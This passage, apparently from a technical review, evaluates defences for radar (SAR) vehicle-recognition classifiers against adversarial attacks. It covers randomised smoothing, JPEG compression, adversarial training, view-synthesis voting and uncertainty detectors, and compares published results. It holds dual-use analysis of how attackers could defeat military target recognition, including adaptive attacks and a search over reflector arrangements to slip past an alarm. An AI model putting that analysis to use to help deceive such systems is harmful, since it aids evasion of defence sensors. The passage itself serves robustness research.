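R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. R is measured as the length of the vector d, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 99%, R is about 2.3σ. More noise therefore gives a wider guarantee, but only as long as the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies.

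JPEG compression is a simpler defence. It splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds off the faint ones. This rounding may remove much of the attack's noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods and PGD-based adversarial training on a ResNet. The table gives the attack success rates. BSR and MEFA are other recent attacks, and SRAW is Zhang and colleagues' own warping attack.

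| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.51% | 45.73% | 63.99% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 74.94% | 49.90% | 71.29% | 43.11% |
| PGD | 79.13% | 48.33% | 77.04% | 46.24% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.69% | 48.85% | 65.03% | 42.59% |
| LoRa-PGD | 69.20% | 45.73% | 70.77% | 48.33% |
| DeCoWa | 76.51% | 43.64% | 77.04% | 73.91% |
| BSR | 73.11% | 48.85% | 75.99% | 69.20% |
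| MEFA | 78.08% | 50.42% | 67.65% | 39.99% |
| SRAW | 81.73% | 62.95% | 79.65% | 78.60% |

Adversarial training was the only defence that clearly weakened all nine attacks. It cut PGD's success rate by about 31 percentage points and SRAW's by 19. A smaller effect on SRAW is expected because the network had trained on noise, not on warped images.

Smoothing achieved very little. LoRa-PGD, DeCoWa and BSR did 0.5 to 2.9 points better against smoothing than against the undefended network, although Zhang and colleagues write that the defences lower the effectiveness of all the attacks. The smaller increases may be due to chance, because the test set is a quarter of MSTAR, probably 1,300 to 1,700 images, which gives each rate a sampling error of about one point.

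JPEG compression did better than adversarial training against four of the noise attacks but barely affected SRAW, which warps the image rather than adding the faint patterns that compression removes. DeCoWa and BSR also remained effective, perhaps because both compute their noise on distorted copies of the image, which favours patterns that don't depend on fine detail.

The JPEG results probably come from tests against an attacker who doesn't expect compression. Outside radar, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack removed most of the protection that JPEG compression and added noise seemed to give.

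Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on clean images only for the undefended networks (98.26% for the ResNet). This omission matters because a defended network could misclassify most clean images and still show a low attack success rate on the few it classified correctly.

A defence does more harm than good if it lowers clean accuracy too far, and this limit can be calculated. Under PGD, the undefended ResNet correctly classifies 98.26% × 20.87%, or about 20.5% of all images. The adversarially trained ResNet still correctly classifies 51.67% of the images it gets right when clean, so it does better under PGD unless its clean accuracy is below 40%. That seems unlikely, given the other results for adversarial training. For smoothing against SRAW, the same calculation gives a limit of 88%, and clean accuracy is much more likely to fall below that.

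### Redrawing the vehicle from other angles

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, replace the random noise with new views of the vehicle. A generative model takes the possibly attacked image and its known viewing angle, and generates an image of how the vehicle might appear on radar from another, randomly chosen angle. The classifier labels several such views, and the majority label becomes the final classification. They hope the new views will preserve the vehicle's identity but not the attack.

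The table gives some of their accuracy results on MSTAR. The budgets are fractions of the brightness range, and the noise for randomised smoothing had a standard deviation of 0.002.

| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing | One new view | Ten new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
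| OTSA, one scatterer | 59.2% | 62.9% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| OTSA, three scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.9% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.6% |

Three OTSA scatterers cut the undefended network's accuracy to 30.5%, but the network was still 85.6% accurate when it used ten new views. These are the best published results against scatterers by a method that doesn't train on them.

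Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Brignac and colleagues report that their method improves clean accuracy from 90.0% to 94.7%. But adding tiny random noise, which should change almost nothing, apparently raised it to 99.5%. The 90.0% baseline is therefore doubtful, and compared with 99.5%, the new views lower accuracy by about five points.

The classifier was also unusually fragile. FGSM with a budget of 0.005, little more than one grey level, reduced its accuracy almost to zero, whereas PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels left the AConvNet of Peng and colleagues with 41.9% accuracy. Adding random noise of 1% of the brightness range cut the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images to 28.9%. Cohen and colleagues train the classifier on noisy images before smoothing it, but Brignac and colleagues seem to have used a classifier without this training.

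Randomised smoothing was unlikely to protect the classifier in this test. With σ = 0.002 and p = 99%, its guarantee covers changes with an L2 norm of up to about 0.005. If the classifier receives the full image of 128 by 128 pixels, even the weakest FGSM attack tested, with a budget of 0.001 per pixel, has an L2 norm of 0.128, which is about 27 times that limit.

The larger doubt is whether the generator can also be fooled. To draw the side of the vehicle that faced away from the radar, the generator has to identify the vehicle using what it learned in training, so it acts as a second recogniser. The attacks were computed on the classifier, not on the generator, so the experiment resembles a transfer test. An attacker who could make the generator draw the wrong vehicle would get a unanimous vote for the wrong label.

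Brignac and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. There is reason for caution because the generator is partly a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. Researchers have often used diffusion models to clean attacked photographs, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a detailed evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated the protection they give.

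### Other ways to signal doubt

A classifier can report uncertainty without being Bayesian. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) recommends ensembles and dropout as practical ways to approximate a Bayesian network for SAR. Its example uses dropout in a ship detector and discards detections with high uncertainty and very low scores. In their work on adversarial attacks in radar, Oveis and colleagues have used ensembles mainly to improve the predicted label.

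Evidential networks need only one run. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced the method, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. The probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are

pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S and u = K/S, with S = Σ(eₖ + 1).

With ten vehicle types and no evidence for any, S is 10, every type has a probability of 10%, and u is 1. If the network assigns 90 units of evidence to the T-72 and none to the others, S is 100, the T-72 has a probability of 91%, and u falls to 0.1. If the 90 units are split evenly between two tank types, each has a probability of 46% and u is still 0.1. So u measures a lack of evidence, while conflicting evidence appears in the probabilities.

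*Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses evidential learning to help a radar detector adapt to images of a different resolution, and cites as an advantage that it needs less computation than Bayesian methods. Other SAR researchers use evidential learning to decide which simulated images or provisional labels to trust during training. None of this work shows whether u rises when an image has been attacked. It may not, because the evidence is an ordinary network output, and an attacker can follow its gradient to increase the evidence for the wrong type.

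Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an image differs from the training data. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trains a classifier on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicle types and tests whether it can flag the other three, as well as less similar images from other sources. With more training examples per type, the classifier became much better at flagging the three missing types, but its performance on images from other sources hardly changed. The missing types come from the same radar and collection as the training data, so only the details of the vehicle distinguish them.

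*Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, a 2021 University of Pretoria dissertation, provides the clearest radar example of a Bayesian network being less overconfident than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data. The method also produced uncertainty maps of large scenes, with the highest uncertainty near shadows and large groups of trees.

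In the dissertation, wrong predictions with high uncertainty were also fed back into training. In a 2022 follow-up, Blomerus reported that a Bayesian network with this kind of feedback improved recall by 11.8% and reduced the false positive rate by 7.08% relative to a baseline. Uncertainty can therefore help find gaps in the training data, even if it turns out to be poor at detecting attacks.

### Why unfamiliar images are an easier test

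Most unfamiliar images differ from the training data in many ways at once and were not chosen to look familiar to the network. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses test sets that range from measured MSTAR images of vehicles seen at a steeper angle to 7,200 images of random noise. A detector's success in flagging the noise is little evidence of how it would handle an image of a tank with one extra bright spot.

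Unfamiliar images that resemble a known class are harder to reject. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a detector based on the classifier's highest probability was tested on CUB, a set of bird photographs. It wrongly accepted 16.3% of the unknown birds overall, but 44.2% of those that the classifier had assigned to a known species with at least 90% confidence. Attacked radar images resemble this second group because they start as images of known vehicles and the attack then pushes the classifier toward a confident answer.

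Some out-of-distribution detectors do catch attacks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a detector that compares an image's pattern of activity near the end of the network with those typical of each class, and reports that it rejected many adversarial images. But Carlini and Wagner's experiments showed that such detectors often fail when the attacker knows about them.

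The difference comes from the attacker's ability to search. If an alarm misses 5% of unfamiliar images, an unfamiliar vehicle that happens to drive past has a 5% chance of escaping notice. An attacker who tries 50 arrangements of reflectors in a simulator, each with an independent 5% chance, has a 92% chance of finding at least one the alarm misses. In practice the chances would not be independent, which lowers the figure, but a search guided by gradients is far more efficient than trying arrangements at random. The attacker can also search in advance on a substitute classifier, though the chosen arrangement would then have to work against the real classifier and its alarm.
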